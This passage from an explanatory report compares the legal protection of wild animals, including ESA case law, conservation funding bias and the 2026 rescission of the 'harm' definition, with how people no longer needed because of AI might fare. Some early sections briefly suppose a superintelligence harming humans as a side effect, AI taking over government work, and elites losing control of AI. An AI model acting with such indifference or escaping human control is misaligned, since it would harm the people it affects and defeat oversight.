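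The issue affected larger elections too. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the winning candidate for governor in Texas had called for a moratorium on data centres. The winning candidate for the Senate wanted to end a data-centre tax break projected to cost the state almost $3.3 billion.

Unlike orangutans whose forest is cleared for a plantation, people can vote. Voting protects even people who are of no economic use to anyone, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. If elections keep working, people could lose their jobs to machines and still decide what happens to their land.

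However, a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, and stopping a building is much easier than redirecting a whole economy. A vote also has an effect only if officials, judges and police carry it out. At present these are people, and most of them have to live with the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue after AI takes over much of the work of government, but would matter less.

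### How an elite differs from a superintelligence

A superintelligence might block out the sunlight or overheat the planet with machines. A human elite would have selfish reasons not to, because it would need clean air and a tolerable climate, but it could still take most of the good land.

A few thousand rich people might have ambitions that used far more land and energy than their homes did. Drago and Laine suggest that some might want to colonise Mars and that all of them would want to protect their position, perhaps at enormous expense. Even a kind ruler could face pressure from rival countries, because a country that spent its tax revenue from AI on incomes for its citizens might fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

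Most members of an elite would have relatives and friends outside it, and would care what others thought of them. If machines made the economy much richer, even slightly generous owners could pay for a comfortable life for everyone. But people would then depend on the character of a few owners and, later, of their heirs. Some Highland landlords took great care to rehouse the tenants they moved, while others evicted people with no concern for what happened to them. Human rulers can also be cruel in ways that an indifferent machine would not be. They might persecute a religious minority or old political enemies even when these people were neither useful to them nor in their way.

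Some of the elite might want other people around. A rich family might prefer a human nurse or cook to a robot, and a ruler might enjoy having obedient subjects. These people would be more like hens than orangutans, because the elite would have a reason to keep them alive but also to control them and stop them leaving.

An elite's desire for human servants would not by itself protect many people. If 10,000 families each kept 100 servants, they would employ a million people, or about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Everyone else would be unneeded, like farm horses after tractors replaced them. A ruler who wanted to govern a whole nation would keep far more people, but might care more about their obedience than their happiness.

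Sympathy between the elite and everyone else might not last. Korinek and Stiglitz think that if the rich pay for technology that makes them far more intelligent than other people, the two groups could grow so far apart that the rich would in effect be a separate species. An elite could also lose control of the AI systems it relied on, which would leave its members as exposed as the people they had stopped employing.

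## Why does the law protect wild animals, and which ones gain?

Conservation laws protect wild animals mainly because people find the animals beautiful, interesting or useful, and sometimes because lawmakers think the animals matter for their own sake. These laws have probably saved many species from extinction, including some that few people have heard of. But governments usually step in only after a species is rare, and they let many individual animals die. Most funding for particular species goes to large mammals and birds.

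The last step of the argument from wildlife is that humans nobody needed would be protected as weakly as wild animals are. How worrying that is depends on how well the law protects wild animals and which ones it protects.

### A value apart from use

Early defenders of wildlife often felt they had to prove it was useful. Banzhaf (2017) quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold on an example from the start of the twentieth century, when people thought American songbirds were disappearing. Ornithologists warned, on what Leopold called "distinctly shaky evidence", that insects would eat everything without birds to control them. Leopold thought they chose this argument because only economic reasons counted.

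The American economist John Krutilla broadened the economic case for conservation in his 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered". Conservation economists had mostly asked whether future generations would run out of timber or metals. Krutilla thought this was now less urgent because technology could often provide substitutes. But nobody could manufacture a canyon or an extinct species, so he thought the main problem was now to keep enough unspoiled nature for people to enjoy.

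People can enjoy nature without visiting it. According to Resources' *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember Krutilla's *Conservation Reconsidered* for its list of reasons to value the environment, which includes being glad that a unique landscape exists. Krutilla noted that some people take pleasure in knowing that North America still has wilderness, although they would be appalled to be in it. If they would pay to keep it, they lose something when a dam floods it, just as a logger loses his timber.

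He also expected this cost to grow. Technology makes electricity and manufactured goods cheaper, while the supply of wilderness can only shrink and people tend to want more of it as they get richer. Suppose, for illustration, that a dam would earn $2 million every year, and that the valley it would flood is worth $1 million this year to the people who care about it. At 5% interest, the dam's earnings are worth $2 million / 0.05, or $40 million, today. If the valley's value grows by 3% a year, it is worth $1 million / (0.05 − 0.03), or $50 million. Keeping the valley is therefore the better choice, even though the dam would be worth twice as much in the first year.

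Krutilla's argument made existence value respectable but didn't lead anyone to pay for it. The owner of the savanna in the earlier example received only $20 of the $140 that his antelope were worth to people who were glad they existed. A government can respond by taxing those people and paying the owner, or by forbidding him to clear the land. To decide how much to do, it may want to know how much those people value the animals.

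### Asking people what birds are worth

Nobody buys or sells the existence of a species, so economists estimate its value by asking people what they would pay to preserve it, a method called contingent valuation. *How Much Is God Worth?*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, reports that by the 1980s economists were using existence value to estimate the benefits of government policies and the damages that polluting companies should pay. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a survey for the state put the loss to Americans who made no use of the area at about $2.8 billion.

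William Desvousges and colleagues tested the method in a study that Exxon funded. They told people that migrating waterbirds were dying in open ponds of waste oil, and asked how much their household would pay to cover the ponds with nets. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average answer by only 10%.

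Critics of contingent valuation concluded that the answers depended little on the number of birds. People may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and reported how much it upset them, or they may have named the amount they usually give to a good cause.

Economists who defend the method, such as Michael Hanemann, blamed the questionnaire. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so people could reasonably think all three were small. The interviewers had recruited shoppers in malls, and defenders thought careful interviews at home would give better answers. Richard Carson reviewed other surveys and found that in most of them people offered more for a larger benefit. In 1993, a panel of leading economists convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration concluded that existence value should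 count if researchers measured it with great care.

The defenders gave good reasons to trust a well-designed survey more than this one. Their main explanation is that people judge a loss by its share of the population. But if so, people will hardly notice 200,000 deaths among ten million birds, even though dying is no less bad for a bird that belongs to a large population.

### Reasons in statutes and treaties

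The main U.S. law on the subject, the Endangered Species Act (ESA) of 1973, protects species that the government has listed as endangered or threatened. Congress gave its reasons in the opening section, *Congressional findings and declaration of purposes and policy* (U.S. Code, 2015). It described every value of threatened species as a value to Americans, finding that they have "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value to the Nation and its people".

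Congress also blamed past extinctions on economic growth and development that went ahead without enough concern for conservation, which fits what this report calls side-effect harm.

Governments gave similar reasons in treaties. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), also from 1973, restricts trade in animals such as elephants and parrots. Its preamble refers to the growing value of wild animals and plants from "aesthetic, scientific, cultural, recreational and economic points of view". The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 lists more human benefits, with aesthetic ones last, but it first mentions the "intrinsic value" of biological diversity, meaning its value apart from anybody's enjoyment or use. Canada's Species at Risk Act of 2002 also begins by recognising that wildlife has value in itself. *Implications of extinction in law* cites the Canadian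 act as one of the few national laws that are very specific about aiming to prevent extinction.

The ESA's supporters valued nature for its own sake as well as for the human benefits the Act lists. *Ethical Convergence and the Endangered Species Act* (2016) finds both motives among the public, the politicians and the conservation groups that backed the law. It treats the Act as evidence for the "convergence hypothesis", the idea that people with these different motives can end up supporting the same policy. Americans have since become deeply divided over the Act.

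A preamble also has little legal force by itself. The governments that recognised intrinsic value in 1992 gave animals no right to enforce it, and the United States never ratified that treaty.

### Who can go to court for an animal

An orangutan can't sue, so someone has to sue on its behalf. American courts hear a case only from a party with standing, which means a personal stake in the result. The Supreme Court has let people base that stake, within limits, on the pleasure of seeing wildlife.

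The first of two leading cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), concerned a planned ski resort. Walt Disney Enterprises wanted to build a $35 million complex for 14,000 visitors a day in Mineral King, a valley and game refuge in California's Sierra Nevada, with a new road through Sequoia National Park. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation, sued the officials who were about to approve the project, and the Court had to decide whether the club was entitled to sue.

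The judges accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can injure the people who enjoy them, just as losing money can. But whoever sues must be among the injured. The club had about 78,000 members, and other groups told the Court that the club ran regular camping trips to the valley. The club chose not to rely on those trips and claimed only a special interest in conservation. By four votes to three, the Court held that an interest was not enough, since any person or group with the same concern could then sue.

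Justice William Douglas, who dissented, would have let the valley sue in its own name, represented by people who knew it well. He pointed out that ships and companies could already be parties to lawsuits. American federal courts did not adopt his idea. The club amended its complaint to mention members who used the valley. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added Mineral King to the national park in 1978.

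Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made the requirement stricter in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Under the ESA, federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before they fund a project that might endanger a listed species. Conservation groups challenged the government's decision that this rule did not apply to projects abroad.

Two of their members described what they stood to lose. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, where American officials were involved in work on the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had visited the site of an American-funded development project in Sri Lanka, where she hoped one day to see elephants and leopards. Asked when she would go back, she said there was a civil war and she would not return the next year.

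The Court agreed that the law can protect an interest in seeing an animal, "even for purely esthetic purposes". However, it ruled that a vague intention to return "some day" did not show that either woman was about to suffer an injury. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result, though he admitted that requiring them to buy airline tickets might seem trivial.

The groups had also argued that anyone interested in seeing or studying an endangered animal should be able to sue, wherever the animal lived. The Court rejected this "animal nexus" theory because it would let anyone who goes to see the Asian elephants in the Bronx Zoo sue over a project in Sri Lanka. Congress had tried to let "any person" sue under the ESA, but it could not override the Constitution's requirement of a concrete injury.

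Courts therefore recognise fewer human interests in wild animals than economists do. Krutilla would have counted a New Yorker's pleasure in knowing that wild elephants exist, but under *Lujan* that pleasure alone doesn't entitle her to sue. Someone who has a ticket to Sri Lanka to see the elephants has a much better chance of being allowed to sue. The elephants' own suffering doesn't count as an injury to either person.

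These limits apply only to private lawsuits, and officials can enforce the law without waiting for a private complaint. To bring such lawsuits, conservation groups have learned to find a member who regularly visits the place in question. This is easy when the case concerns a famous valley, but harder when it concerns a cave beetle that nobody goes to see.

### Species and individuals

Under the ESA, federal agencies must make sure that nothing they fund, permit or do is likely to "jeopardize the continued existence" of a listed species or damage habitat that officials have designated as critical to it. This test concerns whole species, so a new road that will kill some listed birds can pass if enough remain for the species to survive. A separate part of the Act protects individuals by forbidding people to "take" listed animals, which covers killing, capturing and otherwise harming them, but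 officials can permit some of this too.

Most of the reasons Congress gave apply to species more than to individuals. A birdwatcher can enjoy owls as long as there are owls to see, and a biologist can learn about a species without needing any particular member of it. Existence value is similar, because people who are glad that orangutans exist seldom have a particular one in mind.

Protecting species is also more practical than protecting every individual animal. In a stable population, as many animals die each year as are born, and people cause some of those deaths by driving and ploughing. No one could obey a law that banned all such deaths. Lawmakers can more easily limit how rare a species may become.

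The Endangered Species Act defines "species" more broadly than biologists do, including subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates. The government can therefore protect grizzly bears in the lower 48 states even though Alaska has plenty of them. But the Act doesn't protect a grizzly in Alaska, however much it resembles one in Montana.

Conservationists sometimes kill animals of one species to save another. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years because they have spread into the northern spotted owl's forests and are driving it out. A barred owl presumably suffers as much from a gunshot as a spotted owl would, but it belongs to a common species. Cruelty laws do protect individual animals, but they mainly cover pets and other animals in human care, and American ones generally exempt hunting and standard farming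 practices.

### Large mammals, birds and the rest

If protection depends on people's pleasure in animals, the animals people like should get more protection. The economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman tested this in 1996 using data on American federal and state spending on listed vertebrates. They examined whether spending on a species depended on scientific considerations, such as how endangered it was and how distinct it was from its relatives, or on more visceral ones, such as its size and whether it was a mammal, bird, reptile, amphibian or fish.

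Visceral factors explained much more of the spending. Larger animals received more money, and species in less danger tended to receive more. Over half the money went to just ten species, including the bald eagle, the Florida panther and the northern spotted owl. But popularity wasn't the only cause. Officials spent so much on the spotted owl partly because it lived in forests that timber companies wanted to cut.

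*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes a later study by Bellon that measured a species' popularity by its prominence on the internet. Popularity affected American federal funding more than the government's own priority ranking of species did.

The pattern is similar worldwide. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, examined about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years and compared the money for each species with its Red List status. Only about 6% of threatened species received any money, while 29% of the money went to species of "least concern", the Red List's safest category. The projects' 37 funders, both governments and private organisations, spent $1.93 billion in all (University of Hong Kong, *Who Gets the Lion's Share?*, 2025).

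| Part of the funding | Who received it |
|---|---|
| All project funding | 83% went to vertebrates, about 6% each to plants and insects |
| Funding for vertebrates | 85% went to mammals and birds, 2.8% to amphibians |
| Funding for mammals | 86% went to large-bodied species, which make up a third of the group |
| Funding for reptiles | 87% went to the seven species of sea turtle |

More than a thousand species of lizard and snake are threatened, but lizards, snakes and all other reptiles had to share the conservation funding that wasn't spent on turtles. Amphibians are the most threatened group of vertebrates, and their share of the funding has been falling. The figures for mammals come from Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*, which notes that rodents and bats received very little even when they were endangered.

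When a group of animals gets little funding, it can also be harder to see that it needs more. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (Lee, 2025) reports that colleagues of Alice Hughes, one of the researchers, had often switched to other kinds of animal because research on their own was hard to fund, according to Hughes. Freshwater snails have one of the highest recent extinction rates, yet assessments of their status are among the most out of date.

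Guenard's team counted only projects aimed at particular species or groups, which totaled about $77 million a year. People now spend more than $121 billion a year on protecting biodiversity, and much of that pays for parks and other measures that can protect many species at once, including little-known frogs and beetles. So the study is good evidence of which animals funders choose when they choose by species, but it can't show that 94% of threatened species get no help.

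The European Union's LIFE programme has the same bias. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* reports that LIFE projects invested about €970 million in vertebrates and €150 million in invertebrates. Europe has about 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so this works out at roughly €540,000 per vertebrate species and €1,150 per invertebrate species, a ratio of 468 to 1. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because many invertebrates are common and need no project.

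Some conservationists defend spending on popular animals because large mammals need a lot of land, so protecting an orangutan's forest also protects the frogs in it. Donors who would never give money for a frog may give it for an orangutan. This only helps animals that share a habitat with a popular one, so protecting sea turtles doesn't help a mountain lizard. Donors' preference for orangutans also suggests that they are a favorable precedent for how AI might treat humans. Most threatened animals have far fewer admirers, and all three orangutan species are critically endangered despite being popular worldwide.

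### How many species the ESA has saved

Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the law had prevented about 291 extinctions in 45 years. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so they calculated how many species one would have expected to lose:

expected extinctions = number of species × risk of extinction over a century × average share of a century under protection

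The estimate assumes a 67% risk of extinction per century, a figure from earlier work on species that the Red List classes as endangered. The average listed species had been protected for 25 years. For about 1,740 species, roughly the number in the study, this gives 1,740 × 0.67 × 0.25, or 291 expected extinctions without protection.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 67% extinction risk. If the true risk was half as high, the estimate falls to about 146 prevented extinctions. The formula also attributes every prevented extinction to the Act, although state laws and private groups helped many of the same species. All four researchers worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the Act and often sues to have species listed.

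Their count of losses relies on fewer assumptions. Of the 1,747 species, subspecies and populations they examined, 26 disappeared after the government listed them. Four are certainly extinct and 22 possibly so. Even if all 26 are extinct, that is only 1.5% of the total. Another 71 were probably extinct before they were listed, since people had last seen them an average of 24 years earlier.

The Act has helped obscure animals as well as famous ones. One is the yellowfin madtom, a small American catfish that hardly anybody goes to see or makes money from. Biologists thought it was already extinct when they first described it in 1969. They then found a few survivors in two streams, and the government listed the species in 1977. Officials and a private conservation group looked for more and returned the fish to rivers where it used to live, and it now lives in three river systems.

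### Late listing and slow recovery

Most species get this protection very late. In *Too few, too late*, Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022) studied 970 species that the government listed between 1992 and 2020. They found that populations at listing were not significantly larger than in 1985 to 1991, when the median was 1,075 individuals for vertebrates, 999 for invertebrates and fewer than 120 for plants. This was true even though they used the highest estimate whenever the official notice gave a range.

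The Act normally allows two years to decide on a petition to protect a species. The median wait was 5.9 years for petitions from the 1990s, 9.1 years for those from 2000 to 2009 and 3.0 years for those from 2010 to 2020. The last figure is probably too low, because it excludes species from that decade that were still waiting in 2020. Greenwald and colleagues counted 47 species that had died out while the government was considering them.

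Far more species may qualify for protection than the official waiting list includes. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) found documented threats to 2,204 imperiled species that might qualify, more than the 1,682 that the Endangered Species Act now covers.

By 2021, 54 American species had recovered enough to come off the list. Opponents of the Act cite the low number as proof that it has failed. Its supporters answer that recovery takes time. Listed birds, for example, had been protected for an average of 36 years, short of the 63 that their official recovery plans projected they would need. Money is also short. Eberhard and colleagues found that funding per species had fallen by nearly half since 1985.

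More money might not help listed species as much as one would hope. *Protecting Endangered Species* (Gibbs and Currie, 2012) compared official reports on 1,179 listed species from 1988 to 2006. Whether a species was recovering was at best very weakly related to how much the government had spent on it, or to whether it had a recovery plan or designated critical habitat. Officials may spend most on the species in the worst trouble, which would make the spending look less effective than it is.

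### Results around the world

Conservation can also slow a species' decline without reversing it, and a count of recoveries misses this. In *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action*, Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (2024) found 186 studies with suitable data that compared conservation with doing nothing. These contained 665 separate comparisons, which they called trials. For instance, a reserve would count as a partial success if a bird population fell by 10% inside it and by 30% in similar forest outside.

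| Result of conservation, compared with no action | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Improvement, and a better result than with no action | 45.4% |
| Decline, but slower than with no action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
| Improvement, but less than with no action | 11.6% |
| Decline, and a worse result than with no action | 20.6% |

Conservation did better than no action in about two-thirds of trials. It had the largest average effect where people removed or controlled harmful species, mostly invasive ones. On islands, this often means killing every rat or goat, so some of the best results for species come from deliberately killing individual animals.

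Some of the failures were also side effects. In the United States, herbicide sprayed on invasive plants harmed native wildflowers. In India, workers who tore out invasive algae helped it spread. Protected areas sometimes did worse than unprotected ones when nobody enforced the rules.

The result covers only places where somebody tried to help. Half of the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and the team searched only for work in English, so the result may be too optimistic for poorer countries, where many threatened species live and governments have less to spend on guards.

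Elsewhere too, conservation has reduced the danger to some of the most threatened species but has seldom restored them completely, as Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) found in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*. Almost every species that moved into a safer category on the Red List had received some help, according to the University of Cambridge's *Conservation efforts are bringing species back*.

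Many threatened species get little or no protection. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* reports that the main databases record no conservation measures, or clearly insufficient ones, for 58% of the world's threatened land species. For 91% of threatened species, protected areas cover too little of their habitat.

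## Does conservation law forbid harm done as a side effect?

In the European Union, a logger breaks the law if he fells a tree knowing that this will kill the protected bats inside it, even if he only wants the timber. The United States government took a similar view for decades. Since September 2026, it has held that such a logger breaks the law only if he fells the tree in order to kill or catch the bats. Courts have yet to decide whether this newer view is right, and the answer depends largely on what Congress meant by "harm" in 1973.

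### Take, habitat and permits

The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, and officials can extend the ban to threatened ones. To take an animal means to "harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect" it, or to try to do any of these things. The ban applies to everyone, including people on their own land.

The Act's separate protection of critical habitat applies only to projects that a federal agency carries out, funds or permits. A timber company needs federal approval to log a national forest, but usually not to log its own land, where the ban on take was the part of the Act that mattered. According to Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition* (2026), the old definition of harm was the main way the Act affected private activities.

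Take is incidental when it results from a lawful activity but is not its purpose, as when a builder crushes a tortoise in its burrow. Since 1982, officials have been able to permit it if the applicant has a plan to limit the damage and make up for it as far as practicable. The project also must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild. Congress modelled these permits on a plan for San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, which let developers build houses on part of the mission blue butterfly's habitat in return for protecting most of the rest.

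The Act therefore never banned side-effect harm outright. Officials could license some of it if developers paid for conservation.

### What counted as harm

Congress did not define "harm", so the Fish and Wildlife Service did. Its 1975 definition included significant damage to an animal's environment that injured or killed the animal, or disrupted essential behaviour such as breeding and feeding. In 1981 the agency clarified that habitat damage counted as harm only if it actually killed or injured wildlife. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most marine species, adopted a similar definition in 1999.

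The palila, a small Hawaiian bird, feeds on the māmane tree. The state kept mouflon sheep on Mauna Kea for hunters to shoot, and the sheep ate the young trees. Nobody was hunting the palila, but in 1988 a federal appeals court held that the state was "taking" the bird merely by letting the sheep destroy its habitat.

Landowners, timber companies and families who depended on logging challenged the definition. They said restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker had cost them money. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three.

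Justice John Paul Stevens gave three main reasons for the majority. First, in ordinary English a person can harm something indirectly, and if "harm" covered only direct attacks, it would add almost nothing to the other verbs on the list. Second, the Act's stated purpose included conserving the ecosystems that endangered species depend on, but the landowners' reading would have let someone drain a pond even if he knew this would wipe out a listed species. Third, Congress had created permits for incidental take, which suggested that Congress thought the Act banned some unintended harm, since killing an owl on purpose isn't incidental.

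Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed, but only because she read the definition narrowly. In her view, it covered foreseeable death or injury to identifiable animals, including damage that stopped them from breeding. She thought the 1988 palila decision was wrong because the sheep were preventing new forest from growing where no palila yet lived.

### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia argued that to "take" a wild animal had always meant to kill or capture it, and so bring it under human control. The other nine verbs in the definition fit that meaning. He applied the legal rule that words in a list should have similar meanings, and concluded that "harm" must also describe an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal".

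He found support elsewhere in the Act. It bans possessing or selling illegally taken animals, which makes sense for a trapped owl but not for one that starved after its forest was gone. Congress had also dealt with habitat separately, by restricting federal agencies and letting the government buy land. He asked why Congress needed a separate rule for agencies if the ban on take already covered habitat.

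Scalia also answered the argument about permits. A crew fishing for a common kind of salmon may unavoidably catch an endangered kind, so it could need a permit even if the Act didn't cover habitat.

His objection was partly about fairness. He argued that under the government's definition, a farmer could be guilty of taking fish because soil from his ploughed field washed into a river and made it harder for them to breed. He complained that the simplest farmer could find his land "conscripted to national zoological use".

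The salmon example does show a use for the permits, but it is an odd explanation for a provision that Congress modelled on a housing development. Scalia's argument about the word "take" is stronger, since the word does suggest hunting more than ploughing, but Congress defined it to include "harm".

### The 2026 rule

On 14 July 2026 the two wildlife agencies published a rule that deleted their definitions of harm without replacing them. It took effect on 14 September. Most of the reasons they gave in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* come from Scalia's dissent.

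The agencies could argue that his side had now won because courts had changed how they read laws. When the Court decided *Sweet Home*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The agencies argued that *Sweet Home* had approved the old definition only as a permissible reading. They now thought the definition was not the best reading and that they had a duty to drop it.

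*Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* in force. The agencies replied that this protects an old regulation from new lawsuits but does not oblige the government to keep it. They cited O'Connor's 1995 statement that the agency could narrow its definition later.

That is a good argument for letting an agency change its policy, but the agencies said that the Act itself required the new rule. A court that reads the Act differently could therefore strike the rule down even if it thinks officials have some freedom to choose. *Trump bets Chevron’s fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) describes this reliance on the end of *Chevron* as a gamble.

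The rule also reduced the financial value of habitat. To get permits, developers had been paying others to restore or protect land for wildlife. Commenters estimated that about $483 million had gone into species habitat, and that the proposal had already discouraged another $300 million in planned investment. The agencies replied that the money came from a requirement they had no power to impose. In terms of the earlier antelope example, the permits had given some landowners a way to earn money from animals that nobody wanted to eat or hunt, and the rule removed much of that income.

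Supporters of the change say that the old definition made ordinary work on the land risky. Fortozo (2026), in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, reports that farm groups had long complained about its effect on grazing and infrastructure repairs. A rancher could find it hard to know when damage to grassland amounted to injuring a bird. The agencies could have answered that complaint with a clearer definition, but they concluded that the Act's ban on take does not cover habitat damage at all.

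### Bats in a tree and whales in a shipping lane

On the day the rule took effect, Fish and Wildlife Service director Brian Nesvik went further in a memo to his staff. The old definition concerned only the word "harm", but he applied Scalia's test to every kind of take, including killing. ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) quotes his example: "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it". It would be a take only if someone felled the tree to kill or capture them.

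Staff must now look for four things when deciding whether an animal has been "taken", according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026). There must be an affirmative act, somebody must intentionally direct it at an animal, its effect must be direct and immediate, and it must affect a particular animal and not just a population. In the memo's example, a ship that accidentally hits a whale has not taken it, because the ship's course "was not set against the whale".

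A ship collision kills a whale as directly as a harpoon does, and habitat plays no part in it. By the memo's test, the harpoon is illegal because it is aimed at the whale. The test is very close to the distinction between deliberate and side-effect harm, and it leaves side-effect harm legal.

The match isn't exact, because the agencies' July rule still gives the accidental catch of an endangered fish as an example of incidental take, even though the crew wanted a different fish. Presumably the crew's act counts because they aimed it at animals of some kind, whereas a logger aims only at trees. This is hard to reconcile with a memo that requires an act aimed at a particular animal. For the animals, the distinction is arbitrary, since the salmon in the net and the bat in the tree both die because somebody wanted something else.

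Dan Ashe, who ran the Fish and Wildlife Service under President Obama, told the Associated Press that the memo frees people from responsibility even for results that are easy to predict. Finn and Stephens made much the same point about land clearing in Australia.

### The opponents' case

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the July rule on 9 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2026) relies on many of the majority's arguments in *Sweet Home* and adds evidence about what Congress knew in 1973. A Senate report from that year named hunting and habitat destruction as the two major causes of extinction, and the Supreme Court later noted that Congress considered habitat destruction the greater threat. The states find it implausible that Congress would then have banned only the lesser threat on private land.

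The agencies answer that Congress meant to deal with habitat on private land mainly by buying the land. They quote Scalia's account of how the bill's House and Senate managers explained it. Both sides accept that Congress cared about habitat, but they disagree about whether it meant to make landowners protect habitat or to buy the land from them.

The states also argue that the agencies failed to explain such a large change properly and should have studied its environmental effects. The agencies did not prepare an environmental impact statement, saying they were only correcting a legal mistake. They acknowledged in the rule that habitat loss is a significant threat to many listed species.

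Defenders of Wildlife's *Comment on Proposal to Rescind the Definition of Harm Under the ESA* (2025) argued that agencies cannot change a statute by deleting a regulation. The word "harm" is still in the Act, and private groups can sue people who violate it. Whatever happens to the rule, a conservation group could therefore still sue a timber company for destroying an owl's habitat. A judge would have to decide what "harm" means without deferring to the government, so a company that relies on Nesvik's memo is taking a risk.

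### Where the lawsuits stand

The first two lawsuits came on the day the agencies published the rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. One group of plaintiffs sued in federal court in northern California and another in federal court in Washington state. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Services Rescind ESA Harm Definition* (2026) reports that Native American tribes have also sued. On 1 October the groups in the Washington case asked to add a challenge to Nesvik's memo. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) reports that the agency responsible for marine species had issued a similar memo.

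On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in northern California and South Carolina to rule quickly in its favour, without a trial, in four of the cases. Fortozo reports that these were the first of the cases to reach this stage. As of the latest filings, the central question was undecided and the rule was still in force. An appeal is likely whoever wins, and the dispute could well return to the Supreme Court.

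### What still protects habitat

The rules for federal agencies still apply, including to projects on private land that need a federal permit. The government can still buy land for wildlife, states can pass stricter laws, and owners can protect habitat voluntarily. The new rule also leaves existing permits and their conservation plans in place.

For new permits, though, the agencies say applicants will no longer have to explain how they would limit damage to habitat. In the government's view, an owner who needs no federal approval and isn't trying to kill anything will not need a permit under the Act.

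The duties of federal agencies are also in dispute. In March 2026 a federal judge in California struck down four 2019 regulations that had weakened those duties or narrowed critical habitat, and the government has appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interior Appeals Ruling Vacating Endangered Species Regulations* (2026). In November 2025 the administration had proposed bringing back much of the 2019 approach. Also in March 2026, a committee of senior officials exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act's restrictions.

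### Accidental deaths of migratory birds

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 makes it illegal to hunt, take, capture or kill most birds native to the United States "by any means or in any manner", but the ban doesn't mention harming them. It protects common birds as well as rare ones.

In *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans* (1991), conservation groups tried to use the 1918 law to stop the government selling timber from forests where spotted owls lived. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them on that point, holding that "take" in that law meant the kind of thing hunters and poachers do. The judges contrasted it with the Endangered Species Act, whose ban on harm they understood to include destroying habitat. Logging could therefore count as harming an owl under the Endangered Species Act without counting as taking it under the 1918 law, and the judges thought Congress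 had intended this difference. The 2026 rule would largely remove that difference.

*Seattle Audubon* was about habitat, but courts disagree about whether companies are liable for accidents that kill birds directly. Some have upheld convictions of companies whose waste ponds or oil equipment killed birds that landed on or crawled into them. In 2015, however, an appeals court threw out the oil company CITGO's conviction over birds that died in its open tanks, holding that the law covers only deliberate acts against birds. The deaths in these cases were much like those in Desvousges's survey.

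The government's position has changed with each recent president. Interior Department lawyers concluded in 2017 that the law doesn't ban accidental killing. A federal judge rejected that opinion in 2020, and the Biden administration went back to treating such deaths as violations in 2021. Mondaq's *US Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes to Rescind the Regulatory Definition* reports that the department reinstated the 2017 opinion on 11 April 2025. Six days later, the wildlife agencies proposed to delete the definition of harm.

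An oil company can cover a tank with a net for a small fraction of what the tank earns. If accidental deaths are legal, however, the company has no legal reason to do so.

### "Deliberate" killing in Europe

The EU's 1992 Habitats Directive bans the "deliberate" killing of certain protected animals, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that word to include some side effects. In a 2006 case about fox snares in Spain that might also catch otters, the Court held that killing is deliberate if a person intends it or at least accepts the possibility of it. It still ruled for Spain, because nobody had properly shown that there were otters in the area.

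The Court applied this meaning to forestry in its 2021 *Skydda Skogen* judgment. A landowner near Gothenburg planned to fell almost all the trees in a forest where moor frogs and protected birds lived, which would kill some of the animals. In practice, Sweden applied the ban to activities such as forestry only if they threatened the conservation status of the species, so killing a few frogs would be legal if plenty remained.

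The Court rejected this, holding that the ban in the Habitats Directive protects individual animals even when their species is doing well, and even when the work obviously has another purpose. The state of the species matters only when a government decides whether to grant an exception. This protection goes beyond the American rules for federal projects, which depend mainly on whether a species will survive.

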